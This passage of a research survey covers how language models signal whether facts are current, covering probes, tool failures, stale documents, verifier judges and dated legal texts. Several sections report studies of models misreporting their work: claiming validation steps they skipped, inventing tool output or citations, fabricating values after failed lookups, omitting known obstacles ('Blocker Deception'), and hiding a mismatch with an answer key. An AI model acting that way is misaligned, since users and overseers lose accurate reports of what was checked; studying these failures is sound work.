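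The model may also have seen news of changes that took effect after its cutoff, because cutoff dates are approximate and organizations often announce appointments months in advance. The team tested a related concern by discarding training facts whose label would change if the cutoff were up to 12 months off. In an extended set with 18 kinds of fact, this lowered the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.840. But they did not filter the test facts, so the result shows that the method tolerates an approximate cutoff but doesn't rule out that the model had seen such news.

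The probe also has an advantage over the model because it was trained on labels that the researchers made in April 2026. It learned with hindsight which hidden states tend to go with a change, while the model has no such labels when it writes a reply. The hidden states contain information that can be used to forecast a change, but learning how to combine it required data from after the cutoff.

In one experiment, researchers gave two models the same questions about positions that changed hands between the models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of comparisons, which rules out a probe that responds only to the wording of the question. But the result does not necessarily show more than a forecast, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that differ for exactly these facts, and the later model could have read about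 the new holder. The scores may differ because the later model had learned of the change, even if the earlier model had no sign of it.

A sharper test would use matched pairs. For example, two coaches have been in office equally long, at clubs with the same record of dismissals, but one dies a year after the model's cutoff and the other stays. A forecast should give both about the same score. If a probe gave higher scores to the positions that changed, the likely explanation would be leaked news.

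### From hidden states to a caveat

Even if a model's hidden states contain a good forecast, its caveats may be unrelated to that forecast. A probe shows that researchers can extract information from a model, but not that the model's replies depend on it, because hidden states contain a great deal that never affects a given answer.

Elbadry and colleagues also altered the hidden states. They calculated a direction from the average difference between outdated and correct answers about heads of government, then removed it. Across 300 questions, this changed none of Llama-2's answers and between 4% and 10% of the answers from each of three other models. They conclude that the models store the signal but don't use it to produce the answer.

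That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which removed a different direction from the one the probe reads. The two directions share less than 2% of their variance, so removing one gives little evidence about whether the model uses the other. The experiment also measured which name the model gave in replies of at most 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), not whether it added a warning.

So it remains unknown whether the warning "this may have changed" draws on the signal or comes from the type of question, as under the officeholder rule in Anthropic's prompts. To find out, researchers could ask a model about many positions of the same type and see whether it adds the warning more often when the probe's score is high. They could then remove the probe's own direction and count the warnings again. If the warnings became less frequent or no longer followed the score, the model was using something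 like a forecast.

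## Claims that go beyond the check made

A model with a search tool can look up whether a governor has left office instead of forecasting it, but its answer can still claim more than the model checked. The model may not have searched, the search may have failed without the answer mentioning it, or the search may have covered less than the answer implies. In all three cases the reader may see the same sentence, such as "As of June 15, 2026, the primary is on July 21".

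### Skipping an available check

An unsupported answer is hard to spot when it happens to be right. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) describes a way to detect one without knowing the right answer. Bronder, an independent researcher, showed models a table of five candidates and asked whether exactly one of them qualified. In one version of the task, a candidate qualified only if every field in its row contained "yes", and one field in one row had no value. Bronder told the models that a missing value meant unknown, not false, and that they must not guess. The prompt said where to find the missing value, and the models could look it up with a single tool call.

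Suppose Ana has "yes" in every field, Ben has "yes" in every field except the missing one, and nobody else qualifies. If Ben's missing value is "no", Ana is the only candidate who qualifies. If it is "yes", two people qualify, and the correct reply is that the table doesn't establish a single candidate. A program can try each possible value and work out the correct reply for each. A first answer that names a candidate without a lookup is unsupported if

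$$A(V, v_1) \neq A(V, v_2) \quad \text{for some possible values } v_1, v_2$$

where $V$ is the visible table and $A(V,v)$ is the correct reply when the missing value is $v$. By this rule "Ana" is unsupported even if Ben's value turns out to be "no". In the other version of the task, only the newer of two revisions counts, and one candidate's newer value is missing. That resembles a currency question, since the answer depends on an update that the model hasn't seen.

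Qwen3-32B gave an unsupported answer in 33 of 512 first responses, or 6.4%. In one, its reasoning included the point that the missing field could change the result, but it treated the field as "no" anyway. Gemma 4 31B gave no unsupported answers because it called the tool all 512 times. The two models had different prompt and tool formats, and Gemma ran with Qwen's sampling settings instead of the ones Google recommends, so the difference may not come from the models alone. Chance also played a large part, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported answer did so in only one of Bronder's two runs.

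Bronder then restored each of the 33 conversations to the point just after the unsupported answer and continued it with three different tool replies. The replies differed in a single character, a code for the missing value:

| Tool reply | Effect on the 33 answers |
|---|---|
| A value that rules out the answer | The model withdrew all 33 |
| A value that supports the answer | The model kept all 33 |
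| No value | The model changed none |

The meaning of the codes varied between prompts, so the model can't have reacted only to a particular letter. It didn't reconsider after the uninformative reply, so another turn in the conversation wasn't enough by itself. These answers failed the occurrence condition because no check ran, but once a result arrived, the answer depended on it. Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem in the athlete test by Walters and colleagues, where it sometimes endorsed the old club even with the current page in its prompt.

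In a separate experiment, Bronder's software applied the rule automatically. Whenever Qwen3-32B named a candidate without support, as it did in 21 of 64 cases, the software fetched the missing value and asked the model to answer again. Ten of the 21 original answers were wrong and eleven were right by luck. After the lookup, the model corrected all ten and kept the other eleven, so the number of correct answers rose from 54 to all 64, with 21 extra tool calls. A third of the first answers were unsupported here, compared with 6.4% in the larger experiment, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often the model skips checks in general.

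The tasks are artificial and make the gap unusually easy to see. A chatbot that remembers August 4 as the date of Arizona's primary has no empty field to fill. To apply the same rule, a developer would have to treat every fact that can change as unknown after the model's cutoff. "As of today, the primary is on August 4" would then be unsupported unless the conversation contained more recent information, even if the date hadn't changed. This could trigger many needless searches, and Bronder didn't measure how often that would happen in ordinary use.

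### Reporting work that never happened

A model that writes "I checked today" without searching adds a false report to an unsupported answer. Anthropic looked for false reports of this general kind when it tested Claude Opus 5, using an automated review of summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the clearest problem was confident answers that the model's private reasoning couldn't support. In some of these, the model told the user about reasoning or validation steps that don't appear in its private reasoning.

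In a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube, the model's reasoning picked B because B seemed the typical answer to such puzzles, but its reply presented B as the result of comparing how the diagonals meet at the edges. Most of the cases involved mathematics, where it's hard to prove that a model skipped a step because it may do work it doesn't write out. Searches are easier to verify because each one leaves a record. Anthropic also found cases where the model invented program output, file contents or citations for work it hadn't done.

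Anthropic reports a related behavior during internal use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model gave an answer that was seriously misleading about the computation behind it. In Anthropic's example, the model worked out a sum of 3,300 for a multiple-choice question, found that this wasn't an option, and guessed which option the answer key contained. It then left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

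That rate is low partly because it covers all monitored completions, including those that involved no computation or check. If, hypothetically, only 1% of completions claimed to have verified something, then false claims in 0.01% of all completions would be 1% of the completions that made such a claim. Bronder's 6.4% covers only cases that needed a check, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

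Anthropic also scores "false completion claims", which it defines as claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. The scores come from about 3,200 simulated sessions per model, many involving unusual situations. Opus 5 misled users about as often as Anthropic's other recent models, or less often. It misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages slightly more often, but the increase was within the expected noise. These scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often users will encounter the problem. Neither these scores nor the 0.01% figure separates out false claims to have searched.

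A search record has to identify which tool ran, because if a log recorded only that the model had used some tool, a calculation could be mistaken for a search. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", named after a deceptive behavior OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

### Hiding a failed check

A search can also run and return nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models write in that situation. They created 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of fictional internal systems, including banking, medical results and flight status. Each question asked for an exact value, such as the balance of a particular account, that the model could get only from a tool. The software forced the model to call the tool and returned the same unusable result on every retry.

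Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the replies into four groups, which for a corrupted bank balance could look like this:

- *Honest report*: the service returned an unreadable value, so I can't give you the balance.
- *Unfaithful refusal*: I'm not able to access account balances.
- *Hedged answer*: the balance appears to be this, though the value may be corrupted.
- *Fabrication*: the balance is $4,182.30.

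The refusal is unfaithful because the tool does provide balances and failed for another reason. Sethi and colleagues count both unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. Their main analysis covers the 688 questions for which the tool's description included the requested information, because a refusal could be truthful for the others.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies to 10.2% of these questions under a neutral prompt and to 14.1% under a prompt to base its answer on the tool's value. The kind of failure mattered far more than the prompt (each figure comes from 86 questions):

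| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|
| Server error, with an error status | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout, with an error status | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Text cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Result without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
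| Redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |

In the last six rows, the tool's status was "ok", so the model had to detect the failure itself. It did worst when something else appeared in place of the value, even just the word "redacted".

For outdated or unavailable values, the prompt to use the tool's value raised the number of dishonest replies from 6 to 16 out of 86. A stricter version of the same instruction produced 9, and the standard prompt of smolagents, a framework for building agents, produced 17. The instruction to trust the tool may make a model less careful with old data, but with 86 questions and a lower figure under the stricter version, the evidence is thin. The category also combines outdated values with missing ones, so it doesn't give a rate for outdated values alone. (Outdated web pages that a search returns are a related problem with its own evidence.)

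The most direct evidence about caveats is that only one of 5,111 replies was a hedged answer. When a model passed on a bad value, it almost never added a warning. But none of the four groups clearly fits a useful kind of reply, such as "The balance on March 3 was $4,182.30". The judge would count this as hedged if it treated the date as a warning, and as a fabrication if it didn't, even though the reply accurately describes an old record.

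One short addition to the prompt removed most of the dishonest replies. Before answering, the model had to write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, choosing FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. The dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9% (97 replies to 6). Instructions to verify the result, without a status line, left it at 4.5% or 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the addition also listed the forms a failure can take, including empty results and redacted placeholders, which may have helped too.

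Outdated data wasn't on that list. Even so, if all six remaining dishonest replies had involved outdated or unavailable values, the rate for that category would have been 7%, well below the original 18.6%.

The status line could also warn software or users of a failure. The model's reply was an honest report more than 99% of the time when it wrote FAILED, but it fabricated a value in almost half of the replies that left out the line. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the results don't show how often a model would write FAILED when a call had succeeded.

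The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of gpt-oss, and all three fabricated values more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that stronger models handle such failures better. All four models date from 2025, so current models may do better. The judge model came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30 replies.

### Leaving known obstacles out of a report

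Recent models still omit failures from their reports, even ones they know about. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behavior under the name "Blocker Deception".

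This seems to conflict with the near-zero rates for errors that a tool reports as errors. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value, so an honest reply had to either give the value or explain why it was missing. In a long coding task, a missing file is one event among many, and a report can sound complete without mentioning it. Similarly, a chatbot that compiles twenty registration deadlines and can't open one county's page could fill in that deadline from memory and still put "as of today" above the whole list.

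OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. As with the status line, changing the prompt made the reports more honest without retraining. But the instructions are part of Codex, so other products that use the same models may not show the same improvement.

OpenAI also has a test called "Broken Search Tool", which it groups with its tests for deceptive interactions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and in an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A good result on such a test is only limited reassurance. OpenAI cautions, in a note added to the Astra card six days after publication, that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

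### Tools that conceal their own limits

A model can report a search result faithfully and still mislead the reader if the tool's own text overstates what the search covered. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this in an AI research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a digitized archive of 17,807 historical documents. When a user asked for records from 1920, the search tool returned at most 20 documents under the heading "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772 matches. The assistant had no access to the database or the tool's code, so it couldn't detect the other 4,752.

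Limits like these can easily produce a false statement that nothing has changed. Suppose a chatbot searches a state's election notices, and the tool returns the oldest 20 of 60 without indicating that there are more. If notice 58 moved the primary, the chatbot may write "As of June 15, the state has announced no change". That statement is false, even though the search ran without an error and nothing in the returned notices contradicts it.

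Jeffries tested four kinds of omission, with ten cases of each. For every case he wrote two versions of the tool's text, one incomplete and one with the missing details, while the underlying result stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered from both versions five times. An answer counted as an overclaim if it contained a statement that was false or that the evidence couldn't support. These are the results for the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to refine the grading:

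| What the incomplete text left out | Overclaims with incomplete text | With full text |
|---|---|---|
| That the tool had searched only the first million characters | 100% | 8% |
| That the list was only part of the results | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The 62% would have been higher under stricter grading, because Jeffries accepted "the search found 20 documents" and rejected only claims about the whole archive. The same distinction separates "the county guide lists August 4" from "the primary is on August 4".

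The full text included instructions as well as facts, such as an instruction not to say that a search term was absent when the search had covered only part of a document, so the experiment doesn't show how much the facts alone would have helped. Jeffries also chose cases in which he knew the tools' text could mislead, and the models couldn't search again as they could in normal use, so the percentages don't estimate how often such errors occur in practice.

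Labels did little to stop the confusion between ID numbers. Users asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool's text contained only a document number. Even when a label identified it as a document number, most answers presented it as a scan number, and only 7 of 120 correctly stated that the text contained no scan number. Models could make the same mistake with dates. A search result may contain a retrieval date but no publication date, and a model asked how recent the information is might give the retrieval date.

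### Verifiers that read the same text

Some developers use a second model to verify answers, but the verifier often sees only what the first model saw. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool's text supported it. For the first three kinds of omission, each model accepted all 30 false answers when it saw the incomplete text and rejected the same 30 when it saw the full text.

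The verifiers' mistake was understandable, because the incomplete text did seem to support the false answers. Jeffries therefore took 46 false answers that the models had actually written and varied both the question and the evidence:

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with the tool's text only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

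The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and had to judge correctness. A person who compares a reply with a tool log has the same problem. If the log contains only the text the tool gave the model, a claim about the whole archive will appear to match the search. To judge the claim's scope, the person also needs to know what the tool searched.

Developers can find some of these defects by comparing a tool's code with the text it produces. Jeffries wrote a prompt that has a coding agent do this, ran it on two popular open-source agent systems, and found problems in both. In OpenClaw, a tool for fetching attachments searched only recent messages but reported older ones as not found. A maintainer has since merged a fix. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut, so the model could miss a correction near the end of a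 line.

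## Checks that do not establish currency

A search can run without an error and return a complete page, and the answer can still be outdated because the page is. Whether the page still holds depends on its *validity interval*, the period during which a fact or document holds, with a start date and, where known, an end date. A document that holds from date $s$ until date $e$ supports an answer about date $t$ only if

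$$s \le t < e$$

Retrieving the document on June 15 doesn't show that June 15 comes before $e$.

### Old pages that hold and new pages that don't

France's standard corporate tax rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31%, 28%, 26.5% and then 25%, where it has stayed since 2022. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, use this example to show why a search engine struggles with legal texts. The rate is always in article 219 of the tax code, and successive versions of an article often differ by a single number. The text with the 25% rate is more than four years old and still in force.

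A recent document can be out of date too. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards and guidance as numbered documents called RFCs. It published RFC 6312, on mobile networks, in July 2011 and replaced it with RFC 6342 in August. In September, RFC 6312 was only two months old but no longer applied.

The publication date doesn't always give the start of the interval either, because legislatures often pass laws that take effect later. Cymbler and colleagues' collection of French tax law includes versions that take effect as late as 2031. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) therefore proposes that a legal search system should return the text in force on the date asked about, or report that there was none. The system should also identify the legal event that opened each version's interval and any that closed it. Brazil added a right to housing to its constitution in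 2000, so a system that searches only today's text would wrongly indicate that the right existed in 1999.

The end date is usually in another document. A scientific article's abstract, for example, is normally written long before any retraction. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, without web access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They wrongly called only 28 of 34,070 other articles retracted, so they nearly always answered "not retracted", whether or not that was true.

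Official corrections cause a similar problem. The European Union corrects errors in its laws through separate notices and leaves the original publication online. The French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, until a notice changed this to two. The original was wrong from the start rather than outdated, but a reader who checks an answer containing the error against it will find that they match. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label as the original or the correction, those four chose the corrected version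 99% to 100% of the time. Gracia acknowledges that the labels made the answer nearly obvious, but a reader who sees only the original doesn't have that information.

Some websites add a notice to the old page, but a search tool may miss it if it appears only after the page runs JavaScript. Chen and colleagues found that no service they tested could read such content. The model also has to look for the change. When agents recommended people who had died, Phukan and colleagues found that in 13 of 15 configurations, more than three quarters of the failures came from agents that never searched for whether the person was alive. Such an agent may have run several searches on the person's career and found accurate pages each time.

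### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

A search that returns an outdated page can leave the user worse off than no search. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

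The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then asked again with one genuine but outdated document in the prompt. A model's poisoning rate is the share of these questions that it now got wrong:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
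| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers and 12 of 46 legal ones.

These rates overstate the danger of an ordinary search, because the wrong answers were partly caused by the prompt, which told the four models in the table to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt that gave only the document and its year, on about 50 medical questions per model. The rate was 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 75% and 66% with the instruction. Calling the document "most current", without the instruction, raised Qwen's rate to 61% but barely changed Llama's.

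Even the neutral prompt contained one document and nothing to contradict it, whereas a search normally returns several. Models are also often right to follow documents. When the researchers supplied the up-to-date document instead, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong.

An answer can pass a review of the tool log even when the search made it wrong. The search ran and changed the answer, so it meets the conditions of occurrence and dependence. It fails the condition of reach because an old guideline reads the same whether or not a newer one has replaced it. A model could therefore write "As of today, doctors recommend beta-blockers" after a real search that replaced its correct answer with an outdated one.

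A model that warns about a document may still rely on it. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 76 of the 87 outdated documents "uncertain". It had known the right answer without a document in 49 of those cases, but it got 36 of those 49 wrong when the prompt told it to follow the document. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated documents "superseded", but also 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones, so its label was weak evidence that a document was outdated.

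*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in how models use a record of past conversations. In one scenario, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. For changes of this kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized that the old information was outdated in 92% of cases when asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time when a request took the old information for granted. A voter who asks "Since the primary is on August 4, when should I mail my ballot?" likewise takes the date for granted.

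### The same document on two dates

The poisoning test compares documents with different contents. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document, question and pair of possible answers twice, and changed only the date on which the model was to answer. On one date the document still held, and on the other it didn't. The measure is

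$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{outdated}}$$

where $R$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. A model that always follows the document has $G = 0$, and one that follows it only while it holds has $G = 1$. In two further versions of the test, the prompt also gave the date on which the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
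|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B made the required switch from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 7. With an explicit end date, Qwen switched in all 50 cases with both the sentence and the table, while Llama switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

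The paper interprets this as a failure to infer from dates what the models can do when someone states the rule. That is a little harsh, because the dates-only prompt doesn't contain the date of the reversal. A model has to remember it, and a careful person who hadn't followed the subject would do no better. The larger models mainly lacked this information. The smaller ones also had trouble using it, since their scores stayed below 0.5 even when they had it.

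When the larger models did switch, the date was the cause. On up to 20 questions per model, the researchers copied the internal activity at the question's date from one prompt into the other. In Qwen2.5-72B, this shifted the preference between the two answers by 23.08 units on the model's internal scale, as much as changing the date did. Copying the activity around the document's date shifted it by 0.04 units.

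A caveat such as "according to a 2015 guideline, which I retrieved today" gives the reader two true dates but doesn't show whether the guideline is current. It is still better than "as of today" alone, because the 2015 date suggests that the guidance may have changed.

Preferring the newest page does not replace checking for an end date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports that models already prefer passages with newer dates. The researchers added artificial publication dates to passages, left the text unchanged, and had seven models rank them by relevance. Every model moved passages with newer dates up, which made the top half of the results between 0.3 and 1.3 years newer on average. A page could also rank higher if it were given a new date without a new review.

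Ahmed and colleagues built a ranking rule that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, plus a small bonus for language about replacement. For each question, the rule chose from one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, it lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but the rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. With incorrect dates, the rule never selected the up-to-date document.

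### A record with missing replacements

Some publishers record which document replaced which. A system can look up an end date there if the record is complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when the record is incomplete in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They studied verifier models, which they call *judges*, and drew 48 replacements from the official index of RFCs.

Each question has the form "As of this date, which document specifies this subject?" and comes with an answer that cites one document. A judge that objects to every old document would catch all the outdated citations without checking anything, so the researchers built four kinds of item:

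| Item | What the answer cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, after its replacement | Replaced |
| Control | The new document, on the same date | No problem |
| Date control | The old document, before its replacement existed | No problem |
| Decoy | An older document that a newer one updated but did not replace | No problem |

A fault and its date control differ only in the date. The decoy catches a subtler shortcut, flagging any document when a newer one exists on the same subject.

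In a pilot, the date controls showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was objecting to old citations whatever the date. It caught 42 of 48 faults, about as many as the leading models, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Two worked examples in the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5. The four judges in the main study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B, rarely made this mistake. With no record to consult, Claude flagged three date controls and the others flagged none.

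Every main test gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence that stated the replacement or named the other document, so the judge had to infer the replacement. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. Some prompts also included a line from the record. When the record was correct, Gemma caught 47 faults and the other models caught all 48, but a simple lookup without a model would also have caught all 48.

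The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. For RFC 6312, the judge would see both abstracts, with publication dates a month apart, and a line listing RFC 6312 as "in force" on October 1, 2026. These are the results for the 24 faults whose replacements were missing:

| Judge | Texts only | Record lists "in force" | Record lists "no replacement recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
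| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, and with the "in force" line, none caught a fault that it had missed from the texts. In nearly all the misses, the judge passed the answer without reporting any problem. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half, though 12 of the 24 faults were the same. In that repeat, the number of faults caught fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma.

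The "no replacement recorded" line is the more troubling version because it is true. A chatbot could write "I checked the register today and found no replacement", and every word would be accurate. How much such a statement is worth depends on how complete the register is. If it contains a share $c$ of all replacements and lists no false ones, finding no entry should change the odds that a document has been replaced as follows:

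$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - c)$$

Suppose the abstracts alone make a replacement 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1. If the record lists only half of all replacements and shows none in this case, the odds should fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and the judge should still object. If the record listed 99% of replacements, the odds would fall to 0.09 to 1, or about 8%, and the judge should accept the answer.

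The judges' behavior is therefore more reasonable than it looks in the table. The line appeared under an amendment record lookup heading, and nothing in the prompt indicated that half the replacements were missing. Trusting the line also helped with the decoys, where the record was right. The judges wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys when they had only the texts. With a correct record, Claude flagged 4 and the other judges flagged none.

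A judge might also have detected the conflict but had no way to report it. Shah and colleagues tested this by adding "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of permitted reasons. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini could thus often report the conflict when given the option, but the missing option explains little of the other judges' failure to report it.

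### What a warning restored

The researchers also tried two ways of making the judges less trusting. In one, they presented the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger. In the other, they kept the original heading and added a true warning that the record omitted some replacements.

| Judge | Faults caught, of 24: "in force" / unverified note / warning | Decoys wrongly flagged, of 48: "in force" / unverified note / warning |
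|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 / 18 / 22 | 0 / 4 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 / 24 / 23 | 0 / 10 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 / 17 / 17 | 4 / 9 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 1 |

The warning restored nearly all the catches that Gemini and GPT-5.5 had lost. Claude also caught 17 again, as many as it had from the texts, but it had lost only 8, too few for the change to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches.

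The false alarms on decoys came back along with the catches. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges returned to relying on the texts and did not weigh the two sources item by item. They argue that because the record was right about every decoy, a judge that weighed both would have had no reason to flag more of them. This doesn't quite follow, because a judge can't tell which "in force" lines are gaps. Once it learns that some are, it should trust all of them less, including the correct ones. Even a judge that weighed both sources would therefore raise some extra false alarms, and the counts are too small to show whether these judges raised more than that.

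The judges' skill with these texts may not carry over to other documents. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document, and Gemma caught only 2 of 15 replacements whose title had changed. An RFC usually repeats much of the abstract of the one it replaces, which makes the connection easy to see, whereas a contract amendment may look nothing like the original. The test also covers only 36 distinct faults across both random deletions, and the judges reviewed fixed answers rather than writing their own caveats.

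When a caveat follows a lookup, "no replacement found" needs a description of where the system looked and how complete that source is, because the same words can reflect strong evidence or almost none.

### When the older version governs

The cases so far involve a model that uses an old text when a newer one applies, but a question about a past event can require the older text. On March 3, 2017, a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. Current law allows this, but the rule took effect on August 24, 2017, so the order was unlawful. A chatbot that finds the current statute on an official site and writes "as of today, police may order the sample" would be wrong about this case, even though its statement of current law is correct.

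This example comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which tested models on 312 questions about German statutes. In 115 questions, the law had changed after the models' training cutoff, and the new version applied. In one of these, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025, and the objection is valid because of a change in the law on January 1. The other 197 questions required an older version of at least one provision, and 113 of those could be answered from a single provision.

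The models answered in several settings: with no tools, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that read the date of the events from the question and removed every version of the law not in force on that date. One of these then searched by similarity of meaning, and the other had the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table gives the share of answers whose legal conclusion was fully correct, with the similarity search first in the last column:

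| Model | Version needed | No tools | Web search | Filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40% | 47% | 83% / 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24% | 63% | 87% / 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50% | 47% | 73% / 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35% | 64% | 79% / 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Old | 37% | 40% | 50% / 44% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could often reach the right conclusion by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 was right on 40% of the questions about new law without tools, but its reasoning was fully correct on none of them. With web search, it applied the right version of the law in 17% of its answers, compared with 73% to 75% when the system filtered by date. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 56% with web search. Search was optional for the ChatGPT and Claude models, so some of their "web search" answers may have involved no search. For DeepSeek v3.2, separate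 software always ran the search and added the results to the prompt.

The comparison probably overstates the filtered systems' advantage. Prior and colleagues generated the questions from a database of dated statute versions. The filtered systems could search such versions, while the models with web search had to find the right text on the open internet. Every question also contained a date that software could extract. Still, accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter on a subset of questions, so a good collection of laws alone was not enough.

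Evidence that web search favors newer law is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, and Prior and colleagues themselves call their evidence of a general preference for recent law "mixed". They split the questions that needed an older version of the law by whether the events came before or after October 30, 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events were more recent. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues propose that search engines may prefer current versions, but old versions may also be harder to find online.

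Cymbler and colleagues examined the same error in French tax law with eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 209 questions about past tax rules, the models gave the right article and value 3.0% of the time from memory and 2.7% when given the current text of the right article. When a retrieval system supplied the versions in force on the date in the question, they reached 98.3%. The first two figures are low largely because the researchers had discarded questions that any model could answer from memory and, with one exception, those whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% result is more informative because it shows that the models had little trouble reading the right version once they had it.

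For questions like these, the relevant date in a caveat is the date of the events, so an accurate caveat about the blood sample would begin "Under the version in force on March 3, 2017". Today's date is irrelevant, even if a search found the official text this morning.

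## How to test where a caveat comes from

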